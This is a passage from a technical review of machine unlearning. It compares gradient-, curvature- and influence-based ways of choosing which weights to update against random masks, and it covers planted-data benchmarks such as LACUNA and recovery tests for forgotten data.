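| Largest magnitude | 0.25 / 0.90 | 0.27 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.47 |
| Highest Wanda score | 0.28 / 0.88 | 0.33 / 0.86 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| WAGLE | 0.53 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.89 |

Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation treats the answers to be forgotten as bad examples.

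Magnitude and Wanda did badly. Updating the weights they selected barely made the model forget with the first two algorithms, and damaged its other abilities when it was trained to decline. Both scores ignore the forget set, so this is some evidence that using it helps, but a random mask also ignores it and did much better than either. The weights with the largest magnitude or Wanda score may be poor ones to update.

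WAGLE's advantage over a random mask was large only for negative preference optimisation, where retained ability rose from 0.42 to 0.62. In the other two columns, the differences were at most 0.04. Most of the gain in forgetting there came from one of the four measures, a statistical test of whether the model treats forget-set and retain-set questions differently. With gradient difference, the model reproduced slightly more of the wording of the answers it was meant to forget when WAGLE chose the weights than when a random mask did.

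The gains were clearer on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy on general knowledge was 58.2%. Unlearning with gradient difference reduced it to 44.6% when all the weights were updated, and to 55.3% when only WAGLE's selection was updated. WAGLE also removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge. But this experiment did not compare WAGLE with a random mask, and it tested knowledge of a subject, not memorised passages.

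Another test used a model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter books. The overlap between its continuations and the original text fell from 0.165 to 0.074 when the model was trained to decline by updating all its weights, and to 0.043 with WAGLE. The model hardly recited the books before this training, so there was little word-for-word memorisation to remove. With *γ* at 10,000, this result is also mainly evidence for the weighted gradient.

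WAGLE worked best with masks that covered 80% to 95% of the weights. A mask that large identifies a minority of weights to protect, and can't show where a memory is stored. The selected weights were more common in the MLPs and in the parts of the attention layers that produce their output than in the parts that determine which tokens to attend to.

### Choosing the flattest layer

Malekmohammadi and colleagues also justify their choice of weights with influence functions, starting from an existing unlearning method that applies the leave-one-out shift in a single step. They argue that flat weights should be selected because the step divides by curvature and so moves them the most. This supports the rule in their method section, but their abstract states the opposite rule. The influence formula also multiplies by the gradient on the forget set, which their selection rule leaves out, so the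 rule can select flat weights that the step wouldn't move because the forget set doesn't use them.

In their experiments, they choose a whole layer by its average curvature, then update it using only gradients. In a four-layer classifier trained on handwritten digits, some of them mislabelled, updating the flattest layer improved test accuracy the most. With only four layers to compare, the flattest would come first a quarter of the time by chance.

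For a larger classifier, Malekmohammadi and colleagues gave 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels. Test accuracy after unlearning was 86.7% with the selected layer, 85.2% with the last layer and 84.0% after training all the weights further on the retain set. With 5,000 wrong labels, the figures were 85.6%, 84.3% and 83.0%. They report no results for a randomly chosen layer or for the layer with the largest forget-set gradient. They also don't measure how many wrong labels the network still reproduced, so the higher accuracy isn't direct evidence that it forgot them.

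### Influence in the update instead of the mask

SIMU, a method for language models, uses influence functions at a different stage. It builds its mask from gradients of the loss with respect to neurons' outputs. For each neuron in the MLPs, it raises the output from zero to its normal value in a few steps, averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the normal output. The resulting score approximates the effect of switching the neuron off completely, so it doesn't vanish when the model fits an example perfectly.

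In the earlier example, with a weight of 2, an input of 5 and a target of 10, the ordinary gradient is zero. With five steps, the gradients are −8, −6, −4, −2 and 0. Their average times the output of 10 is −40, reasonably close to the true change in loss of −50. The printed formula therefore gives a helpful neuron a negative score, but the selection rule keeps high positive scores, so the code presumably reverses the sign.

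SIMU's link to influence functions is the optimiser it uses to update the selected neurons and the attention layers. The optimiser divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its curvature and limits the size of the result, so each step resembles the diagonal leave-one-out shift. The mask is meant to limit the damage from errors in the curvature estimate.

On TOFU, the mask for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 contained 722 of 131,072 neurons. Adding the mask to the same updates raised the share of retained questions answered correctly from 72.3% to 78.0%, but it also raised the share for the forget set from 10.3% to 20.0%. The combined score stayed at about 0.796. On LUME, a benchmark with invented stories, fake personal details and real training documents, the mask improved both forgetting and retention, and the combined score rose from 0.607 to 0.659.

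*SIMU* does not compare its masks with random ones. Freezing more than 99% of the MLP neurons would probably protect the retained answers whichever neurons remained adjustable. For OLMo, a model with 1 billion weights, the masks covered 70% to 90% of the neurons and the improvements were smaller. On LUME, leaving out neurons that also mattered to the retain set made the OLMo results slightly worse, although it should have helped if memories had their own neurons. After unlearning, the model often answered forget-set questions with a string of repeated digits, which a model retrained without the forget set would not be expected to do.

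### Choosing examples instead of weights

Influence functions can also reduce the work of unlearning by showing which examples need it. Removing an example with high self-influence should change the model, but the score doesn't show which weights would change. Kleiman and colleagues leave examples with low self-influence out of the forget set, arguing that there is little to unlearn if the model would have answered correctly without training on them.

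They tested this by retraining classifiers without the lowest-ranked examples. They could leave out about 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or about 8,000 examples from a question-answering dataset, before accuracy on the omitted examples fell noticeably. When they removed low-ranked examples from both the forget and retain sets before running leading entries from the NeurIPS competition, unlearning took up to 50% less time with similar accuracy.

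The evidence on privacy is weaker. A simple membership inference attack was right 50.9% of the time after the winning entry unlearned the full forget set, and 50.7% of the time when the procedure skipped examples in the bottom 60% of the ranking. The attack barely beat guessing after full unlearning, so it could hardly detect a difference when examples were skipped. A stronger attack that judges each example separately might still find traces of the skipped ones.

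In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) do choose weights, but to find influential training examples. They give each layer or similar group of weights a multiplier that determines how much its gradients count when comparing a training example with an output. No correct answers are available for learning these multipliers, so they start from an existing method's ranking, treat the top examples as provisionally correct, and adjust the multipliers to make these examples stand out more from the rest. The adjustment usually takes less than a minute.

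To measure accuracy, they trained models on different subsets of the data and correlated the predicted changes in output with the actual ones. The table shows this correlation as a percentage.

| Model | Method | Without multipliers | With multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional classifier | Plain gradients | 11.4 | 23.9 |
| Convolutional classifier | TRAK | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Vision transformer | Plain gradients | 9.7 | 17.6 |
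| Vision transformer | TRAK | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2, small version | Plain gradients | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-2, small version | TRAK | 12.7 | 14.6 |
| GPT-2, small version | EK-FAC | 15.1 | 18.3 |

TRAK and EK-FAC both use approximate curvature. In the image classifiers, plain gradients with one multiplier per group did better than TRAK without multipliers. In the language model, curvature helped more than the multipliers did. The multipliers show which layers have gradients that are useful for tracing an output to its sources. Those layers don't necessarily store the examples, since their gradients may be useful just because they are less noisy.

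### Accuracy and cost compared with plain gradients

The full Hessian is too large to compute for big networks, so influence methods approximate it. For chest X-rays, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) approximates the Hessian for only the last layer. This can be enough to find suspicious examples, but it cannot locate memories stored in earlier layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used better approximations to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

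Hong and colleagues found that more accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. Most of the error came from the eigenvalues that K-FAC assigns to its directions. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit ranks directions by these values, so it may select some wrong directions even if the low-importance rule is right.

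However, plain gradients can identify memorised examples about as well as influence functions can. On CIFAR-100, Kleiman and colleagues compared several rankings with published memorisation scores. The rank correlation was 0.35 both for influence with an approximate Hessian and for the size of each example's gradient, and 0.05 for a random ranking. Recording the gradients took almost no extra computation, but they came from early in training, before the network had fitted the memorised examples closely, so someone who has only the finished model can't obtain them. Self-influence was still better at finding examples that the network could do without.

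Choosing weights is fairly quick if the method avoids the full Hessian. WAGLE took 4.2 minutes to compute its mask, compared with 0.6 minutes for Wanda and about 30 minutes for the unlearning that followed. But WAGLE assumes the same curvature for every weight, sharpness-aware selection doesn't use the forget set, and SIMU uses curvature only after choosing its neurons. None of these methods selects weights by the leave-one-out shift itself, so their results don't show whether dividing by curvature gives a better mask than using gradient size alone. SSD's ratio comes closest to such a test, and its results varied widely between networks.

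## Comparing importance scores with random selection

Researchers can test whether a localised method's mask has found useful weights by replacing it with a random mask of the same size. They keep the starting model, objective, data and number of training steps the same, so any difference in the result comes from the choice of weights. The method could work well even with a poorly chosen mask, because freezing most of a network limits the damage whichever weights remain adjustable, and the unlearning algorithm might work just as well on a different set.

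### Why a random mask can work

If an unlearning algorithm takes a small step along the gradient of its objective, the objective falls by about

$$\eta\sum_{i\in M} g_i^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate, *M* is the mask and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of the objective for weight *i*. A random half of the weights keeps about half of this sum, so it slows the algorithm but doesn't stop it, and a higher learning rate can make up the difference. A mask of the weights with the largest gradients keeps more of the sum and works faster.

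The sum doesn't include the harm the step does to the model's other abilities. This harm depends on what else the selected weights do, so choosing the weights well may help more with preserving abilities than with forgetting.

### Four ways to forget a class

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) applied this control to SalUn, which updates the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. They made ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, forget one class at a time by training it on wrong labels for that class and correct labels for the rest. In separate runs, they updated the half of the weights that SalUn selects, a random half, the half with the highest Fisher information, or all the weights. They did this for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten CIFAR-100 classes, with three random seeds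 each.

The first three versions in the table below all stopped the network from giving the forgotten label. Habbati and colleagues then looked for the class in the network's internal features, the 512 numbers its last layer uses to compute an answer. In their prototype test, an attacker averages the features of five images from the forgotten class and checks whether new images of that class lie closest to this average. The table shows how often they do.

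| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| All weights updated | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of more than five percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the data ruled out a difference that large for every pair of masks. In tests on three classes, SalUn also had no consistent advantage with masks covering 10%, 30% or 70% of the weights.

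On CIFAR-100, the prototype test varied too much between classes to show whether the choice of mask mattered. Results from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the features, were clearer, differing by at most 0.6 points between SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask. But a linear probe is a weak test of forgetting, because the features a network learns from other classes are evidently enough to distinguish a new one. On CIFAR-10, the probe recognised the forgotten class 98.0% of the time after SalUn and 91.8% of the time in a retrained network, which was never trained on that class.

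The experiment also removes whole classes, which networks mostly learn as general patterns, so it doesn't show how a random mask would perform on individually memorised photographs.

### Why the masks gave similar results

Habbati and colleagues attribute the similarity to the concentration of the gradient in late layers. Before any mask is applied, the last two of the network's four blocks and its output layer contain about 92% of the squared gradient on the forgotten class for CIFAR-10, and about 81% for CIFAR-100. However, their breakdown of the masks by layer implies that these parts also contain about 94% of the weights. The gradient is therefore no more concentrated there than the weights are, and a random mask will also fall mostly in these layers.

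They also argue that SalUn's masks are not specific to a class. They measure overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves of a network have an index of about 0.333, and the masks for different CIFAR-10 classes averaged 0.397. The excess, as a share of the largest possible excess, is

$$\frac{0.397-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx 0.096$$

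and it ranged from 0.09 to 0.11 across datasets and seeds. Habbati and colleagues describe this as heavy overlap, but it means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance. Such a low overlap could mean that each class has its own weights, or that much of the ranking is noise. Computing the mask for one class twice, from different images, would help to distinguish these explanations.

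The Fisher mask and SalUn's mask largely coincide. Their Jaccard index was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, so they shared about 91% and 97% of their weights. This may be partly because Habbati and colleagues average the gradients in each batch before squaring them, as some continual-learning software does. With few batches, this ranks the weights in nearly the same order as the total gradient does. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, a tenth as many as a CIFAR-10 class, which would explain the greater overlap. Results with the Fisher mask therefore provide little independent evidence about a second importance score.

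Habbati and colleagues also found that, with or without a mask, the networks assigned most images of each forgotten CIFAR-10 class to the same wrong class. They attribute this to the geometry of the features, but the wrong class was always the next one in alphabetical order. Aeroplanes were classified as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and so on, with the last class classified as the first. The procedure for choosing wrong labels therefore probably favoured the next class. The comparison between masks is still fair if they all used the same procedure, but such labels may have kept the images of a forgotten class grouped together, making the class easier to recover.

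In a more informative test, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the output layer and updated only the remaining 24.8% of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, however, the prototype test recognised the class 59.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% before unlearning and 25.5% with SalUn's mask. The linear probe's result barely changed. The choice of layers can therefore affect what remains inside a network even when its answers look the same. A random mask covers every layer, so its success doesn't mean any set of weights would work.

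### Random weights in language models

Lee and colleagues at Hanyang University, who did not develop WIG, made a similar comparison with language models. They made the models forget 10% of the answers to TOFU's questions about fictitious authors. These answers count as memorised data here because a model can know them only from training.

Their masks consisted of value vectors. A value vector is the list of a neuron's outgoing weights in the MLP, and the neuron adds it to the layer's output in proportion to its own activity. They updated 10% of these vectors with negative preference optimisation and compared a random selection with three localisation methods:

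- Activations favours neurons that are active on the forget set and have large value vectors.
- MemFlex looks for vectors with a large gradient on the forget set that points in a different direction from the gradient on the retain set.
- WAGLE's score for a vector is the average of the scores of its weights.

One unlearned model may have forgotten more than another only because it has lost more knowledge overall. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of each unlearned model with those of the original in steps of 5%, and measured forgetting and retention at each step. The area under the curve is larger if the model forgets more for the same loss of answers it should retain. They also measured forget quality at the point where general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its original level. Forget quality is a statistical comparison with a retrained model on a logarithmic scale, where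 zero is best.

| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B, area | Forget quality | OLMo 2 7B, area | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

Random selection was best on every measure, although no method came close to a retrained model. The original models scored −20.4 and −21.1.

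The learning rate for the random selection was six times WAGLE's, so the comparison was not perfectly matched. This difference is consistent with the formula above, since weights with larger gradients change the model faster. But Lee and colleagues also ran two tests with the same learning rate for both. With 5% of the value vectors, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than the random selection (0.526 to 0.521) but worse forget quality (−16.8 to −14.3). With 80% of the individual weights, as in WAGLE's original design, WAGLE was slightly worse on area (0.532 to 0.536) and clearly worse on forget quality (−13.5 to −11.4).

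The 80% test conflicts with WAGLE's best original result, in which its mask preserved much more of the model's ability than a random mask did with the same unlearning algorithm. Jia and colleagues used an older Llama model and different measures, and they compared the masks at a single point instead of along a curve. WAGLE's advantage may depend on those choices.

### Updating the weights that store the facts

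Random selection might have outperformed the localisation methods only because those methods chose the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues therefore built models in which they knew where the facts were stored.

1. They trained a model on the retain set alone. This is the retrained model that unlearning aims to match.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors as the storage region and taught the model the forget set by changing only those vectors.
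3. They made the model forget these facts again by updating either the storage region or an equally large region elsewhere.

The table shows the area under the curve, averaged over five random seeds, for four unlearning algorithms. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, especially for tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to answer "I don't know" instead of giving the original answer, and representation misdirection disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set.

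| Algorithm | Llama, storage region | Llama, other region | OLMo, storage region | OLMo, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With forget quality included, the storage region did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. Five seeds are too few to rule out a small advantage, and Lee and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but the average areas differ by at most 0.007. A test with invented personal details from LUME gave similar results: 0.482 for the storage region and 0.473 for the other region.

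This is surprising because returning the storage region's weights to their values before step 2 would restore the retrained model exactly. An unlearning algorithm that uses only the model's answers has no direct way to find those values, so Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct objective, training each MLP to reproduce the retrained model's outputs. In Llama, updating the other region still matched those outputs about as well as updating the storage region did.

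This is possible partly because an MLP's output is a sum over neurons, so a change in one value vector can cancel a change in another. Suppose learning a fact added 4 to a number in neuron A's value vector, and the question about that fact gives A an activity of 1 and neuron B an activity of 2. Subtracting 2 from the corresponding number in B's vector restores the old output, because 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. But the fact is still in A's vector, and a rephrased question that activates A but not B would produce the extra 4 again.

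Different sets of weights can therefore be equally effective for changing a model's answers, even if only one of them stores the information. Boglioni and colleagues interpret this experiment and the earlier one on editing facts as showing that success does not depend causally on updating the weights that localisation methods select. However, the experiment artificially confined the facts to a fixed tenth of the value vectors. Ordinary training changes all the weights, including those in the attention layers, which Lee and colleagues did not study.

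### Where an update works best

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, treat finding where information is stored and choosing where to update as separate problems. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, either by changing some of the original weights or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices alongside them. A localisation score distinguished the two storage places almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981.

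The next experiment tried to remove 36 facts by updating each place in turn, with about 6 million adjustable weights in both cases. Updating LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36, and the better place to update was where the fact was stored for only 17. The figure of 17 is weak evidence that storage location is irrelevant, because it follows almost entirely from LoRA's overall advantage. If half the facts were stored in each place, as the paired design suggests, an option that nearly always works better will match the storage place about half the time. The experiment does show that updating LoRA can remove a fact stored elsewhere more effectively than updating the place where it is stored.

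Qian and colleagues therefore score each value vector by the predicted effect of updating it:

$$s=\frac{e_F-\max\{e_R,\,e_P,\,0\}}{|e_N|+\epsilon}$$

Here *e<sub>F</sub>* is the predicted forgetting, *e<sub>R</sub>* the harm to the retain set, *e<sub>P</sub>* the harm to other abilities that need protection, and *e<sub>N</sub>* the effect on unrelated behaviour. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Each prediction comes from multiplying the gradient of the unlearning objective by the gradient of the quantity being predicted, so the score depends on the unlearning algorithm. The masks for negative preference optimisation and its simplified version, SimNPO, had a Jaccard index of only 0.143, so they shared about a quarter of their weights.

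On a version of TOFU, methods were scored by forgetting minus collateral damage. This selection method scored only 0.005 higher than random selection with negative preference optimisation and 0.007 higher with SimNPO. Part of that lead came from a further step that can revise the mask late in unlearning, whose effect Qian and colleagues measured in separate runs. Random selection also beat seven of the nine other methods. WAGLE scored about 0.13 lower than random selection with one algorithm and 0.29 lower with the other.

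Random selection did much worse on LACUNA, a benchmark by Boglioni and colleagues with personal data planted in known weights. The table shows some average scores on the same kind of measure, where higher is better.

| Selection | Negative preference optimisation | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.11 | 1.04 |
| Qian and colleagues' storage control | 5.84 | 1.49 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 |
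| FILA, based on Fisher information | 5.36 | 1.61 |
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1.33 |

All nine other methods in the full comparison beat random selection with SimNPO, and eight did with negative preference optimisation. This comparison is the clearest case in which choosing the weights helped, but the best choice depended on the algorithm. Projected Causal, a method based on causal interventions, fell from first place to eighth when the algorithm changed, while FILA rose from eighth to second. The storage control came sixth of ten both times, ahead of random selection.

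It is unclear why selection helped on LACUNA but hardly at all on TOFU. Planting may concentrate the data in fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning does, which would let a good mask capture more of it. But Lee and colleagues also confined their facts to a known region and saw no benefit from updating that region, so concentration alone does not explain the difference.

### Positive results with and without the control

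Many favourable results for localised unlearning come from comparisons with updating every weight, which cannot show whether the benefit comes from which weights are updated or how many. In *SalUn*, adding the mask to training on random labels reduced the average gap to a retrained CIFAR-10 classifier from 7.15 to 1.15 points. Most of the improvement came from a membership inference measure, where the gap fell from 24.5 to 1.5. With gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, the mask only reduced the average gap from 4.12 to 4.06.

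The paper's only comparison with a random mask is a set of sample pictures from an image generator that had to forget aeroplanes. With the random mask, the generator sometimes produced noise, and its pictures of other classes got worse. This suggests that the choice of parameters mattered there, but the comparison covers only one class in one generator. The table lists what the tests described so far show about random masks of equal size.

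| Method | Random mask tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Yes, for one image generator | Better sample pictures with SalUn's mask |
| GRIN | Yes | On TOFU, similar forgetting and better retained answers |
| WAGLE | Yes, on TOFU | Much better retained ability with one of three algorithms |
| WIG | Yes | Better for a whole class, but random masks were competitive for random images |
| SIMU | No | Unknown |
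| Kookmin entry | No | Unknown |
| Rewinding vulnerable weights | No | Unknown |

Where GRIN and WAGLE beat random selection on TOFU, the benefit was mostly in retaining what the models were meant to keep. This fits the earlier argument that a random mask can produce forgetting but does not specifically protect other abilities. Habbati and colleagues' equivalence tests in the SalUn experiment cover only the forgotten class, so they could miss a similar benefit.

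GRIN's result on questions about cyberattacks looks like an exception, because its mask removed more of the knowledge than a random mask did. If the random mask only removed knowledge more slowly, a higher learning rate or more steps might have closed the gap. Comparing the two masks across the full trade-off curve between forgetting and retention, as Lee and colleagues did for WAGLE, would show whether GRIN's advantage remains.

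## Tests with known storage locations and attempts at recovery

Comparing a selection of weights with a random mask can show whether the selection is useful for unlearning, but a useful selection may not contain the weights that store the forget set. Checking whether it does requires a model in which we know where the data is stored. Researchers build such models by letting certain examples change only certain weights during training. They also try to recover data that seems to have been removed, to see whether it was still in the network.

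### Why one score cannot check another

Two scores that select nearly the same weights in an ordinary network may both be right, or both may be wrong in the same way. For example, Habbati and colleagues' Fisher mask largely coincided with SalUn's mask, perhaps only because both came from the same averaged gradients. When two scores select different weights, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

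Boglioni and colleagues call this problem circularity, and avoid it by fixing the storage place before the model sees the data.

### Injecting and deleting passages

At the 2024 NAACL conference, Chang and colleagues presented the first systematic comparison of this kind for language models. Their injection benchmark uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, after the models' training text was written. For each sentence, the researchers randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons and trained only their value vectors until the model had memorised the sentence almost perfectly. Each localisation method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and its recall is the share of the injected neurons that it selected.

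They compared five methods:

- Activations is the method of that name that Lee and colleagues also tested.
- Integrated gradients scores neurons in much the same way as SIMU.
- Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and measures the effect on the passage.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from pruning, learn a gate for every neuron. With the model's weights fixed, they close as many gates as they can while keeping the loss on the passage low.

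Slimming and Hard Concrete use gates similar to those that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used to remove attention heads, but apply the opposite rule. The two methods keep the parts of the model needed for one memorised passage and treat those parts as the passage's location.

All five methods did far better than chance. When 0.1% of the neurons held the injected sentence and Hard Concrete selected 0.5% of all neurons, it found more than 80% of those holding the sentence in three of four models. Integrated gradients is the closest of the five to the gradient scores used for unlearning. When it selected only as many neurons as held the sentence, it found 14% to 54% of them, depending on the model. When it selected five times as many, it found 30% to 85%.

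The deletion benchmark uses passages that the models memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that a method had selected for one passage, then measured the share of tokens that the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in other memorised passages. The table shows the changes in percentage points for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights when 0.5% of its neurons were switched off.

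| Method | Target passage | Other memorised passages | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activations | −26.8 | −8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 |

The random neurons are a weak control because removing them hardly affects the model. The other memorised passages are a better control, and every method damaged them. Integrated gradients looks the most selective, but it erased much less of the target than the two pruning methods. Hard Concrete, with 0.1% of the neurons switched off, lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the others, about as selective as integrated gradients at 0.5%. In a smaller Pythia model, the same comparison favoured integrated gradients.

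Zero-Out directly measures the effect of removing a single neuron, but it was not the best method on either benchmark. The effect of removing many neurons together evidently differs from the sum of their separate effects, as Hassibi and Stork found for individual weights. Slimming and Hard Concrete may do better because they choose the whole set of neurons at once.

The damage tended to spread to related passages. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also harmed the recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in the same way. Chang and colleagues suggest that the methods may be imprecise, or that the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could find a set of neurons that belongs to one passage alone.

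The injection benchmark avoids this difficulty, but its labels are also imperfect. A model may learn a sentence without using every value vector it is free to change, and a method would then be penalised for leaving out an unused one. Recall was higher when the researchers injected a sentence into 0.1% of the neurons instead of 1%, even though a random guess was ten times less likely to be correct. This fits their suggestion that a smaller set leaves fewer neurons unused. The models also trained on a single sentence without any ordinary text, which may leave a stronger trace than normal training does.

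### LACUNA

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, plants data in individual weights while the model continues to learn from ordinary text.

1. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. The input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks were not eligible.
2. They continued the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with documents and questions about these people. Text about a person changed only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight.
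3. They trained the last two blocks to answer questions, using 150 of the people.
4. They kept the people whose details the model could now give. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, phone number, driver's licence and birth city), 100 people form the forget set and 100 form the retain set. The two sets come from different groups.

The forget set's three groups together occupy 15% of the eligible weights. Masks of 1% or 2% per group were too small for the models to memorise the details reliably. Even with 5% per group, the models memorised fewer details than models that could use all their weights, but they scored close to the original models on general benchmarks.

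To measure localisation precision, Boglioni and colleagues score each weight by how much an unlearning method changed it. The precision is an AUC, the probability that a random weight inside the forget set's mask has a higher score than a random weight outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask change by 3 and 1, and two outside change by 2 and 0. Of the four pairs of one inside and one outside weight, the inside weight changes more in three, so the precision is 0.75. A method that changes weights without regard to the mask gets about 0.5.

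They also tried scores that measure whether a change reverses the one made by planting the data, and scores that compare the change with that in a model without planted data. They report whichever score gives the highest precision, so the results favour the methods.

The tests covered three existing methods. SimNPO updates all the weights, while MemFlex updates only the parts of the model it selects using their gradients. AlphaEdit overwrites facts in certain MLP layers, restricting its changes to directions that should not affect other facts. For comparison, OracleGrad receives the true mask and applies gradient difference, a much simpler algorithm, only to the weights it marks. The table shows the results for email addresses. The last two columns give the change in a general knowledge score, in percentage points.

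| Method | Precision, 1B model | Forget-set tokens correct, 1B | Retain-set tokens correct, 1B | General knowledge, 1B | General knowledge, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

OracleGrad's precision is high by design, since it can't change anything outside the mask. It is below 1, probably because some weights inside the mask hardly moved. More surprisingly, SimNPO suppressed most of the email addresses even though its changes were almost unrelated to where the addresses were stored. Precision was about the same for the other kinds of detail and in the larger model. MemFlex and AlphaEdit can change only the parts of the model that they select, but their precision within those parts was no better.

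OracleGrad caused the most forgetting and did little damage elsewhere, which suggests that knowing the storage location helps. However, it differs from SimNPO in its algorithm as well as its mask, and it leaves about 85% of the eligible weights fixed. Boglioni and colleagues don't report running gradient difference with a random mask of the same size, which would separate the effect of location from these other differences. Qian and colleagues later provided part of this evidence, since their storage control beat random selection on LACUNA.

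### Recovery after further training

If a method has only hidden the data, a little more training may bring it back. Boglioni and colleagues tested this by training the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people, in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then questioned each model 200 times about every person in the forget set and counted the people whose details it revealed at least once.

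Recovery attempts restored many email addresses after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues see this as a sign that precise changes erase data, whereas imprecise ones only make it harder to reach.

For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did, although its precision was close to chance. With MemFlex, whose precision was also at chance level, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. A method could therefore pass this test without high precision. SimNPO also lowered the larger model's general knowledge score by more than 25 points, so that model's failure to reveal a detail may partly reflect damage to the model.

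SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak details of the same people, which suggests that some items are hard to remove whichever weights a method changes. The attack is simple, and a stronger one might recover details that it missed.

### Raw scores and planted weights

LACUNA's precision measures where an unlearning method changed the weights, not how a raw gradient or Fisher score ranks them. The two can differ because many optimisers rescale each weight's step, so a weight with a small gradient may move almost as far as one with a large gradient.

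Plain gradients are likely to do badly on LACUNA's masks because they measure how much the loss depends on a weight now, not how the weight got its value. Curvature has the same limitation. Suppose an output is the sum of two weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and both weights start at 1. The target is 10, but training may change only the first weight and stops when that weight reaches 8.9, so the output is 9.9. If the loss is half the squared error, both weights have a gradient of −0.1 and a curvature of 1, although training changed only the first.

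In a real matrix, the inputs differ from weight to weight, but a random mask is chosen without regard to those differences. Gradient size and Fisher information should therefore rank the planted weights little better than chance. The example also suggests why SimNPO's precision was so low. An unlearning algorithm can lower the output through either weight, and the gradient does not show which one was trained.

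The weighted gradient does differ in this example, at 0.89 and 0.1 in absolute value, because the first weight has grown. But this difference is a weak signal in LACUNA. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect masked training from the model's components, and it scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing.

Planting data in whole neurons makes the task easier for some scores. Integrated gradients estimates the effect of switching a neuron off, which depends on what the neuron's outgoing weights have learned. That may be why it found many of Chang and colleagues' injected neurons. Multiplying each of a neuron's outgoing weights by its gradient and adding the results gives a similar quantity, the neuron's output times the gradient with respect to that output. This sum could therefore detect neurons with planted data even where the gradients of single weights could not.

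Qian and colleagues' localisation score did well at distinguishing a model's original weights from matrices added alongside them, which is a much coarser task than picking out individual weights scattered through the same matrix.

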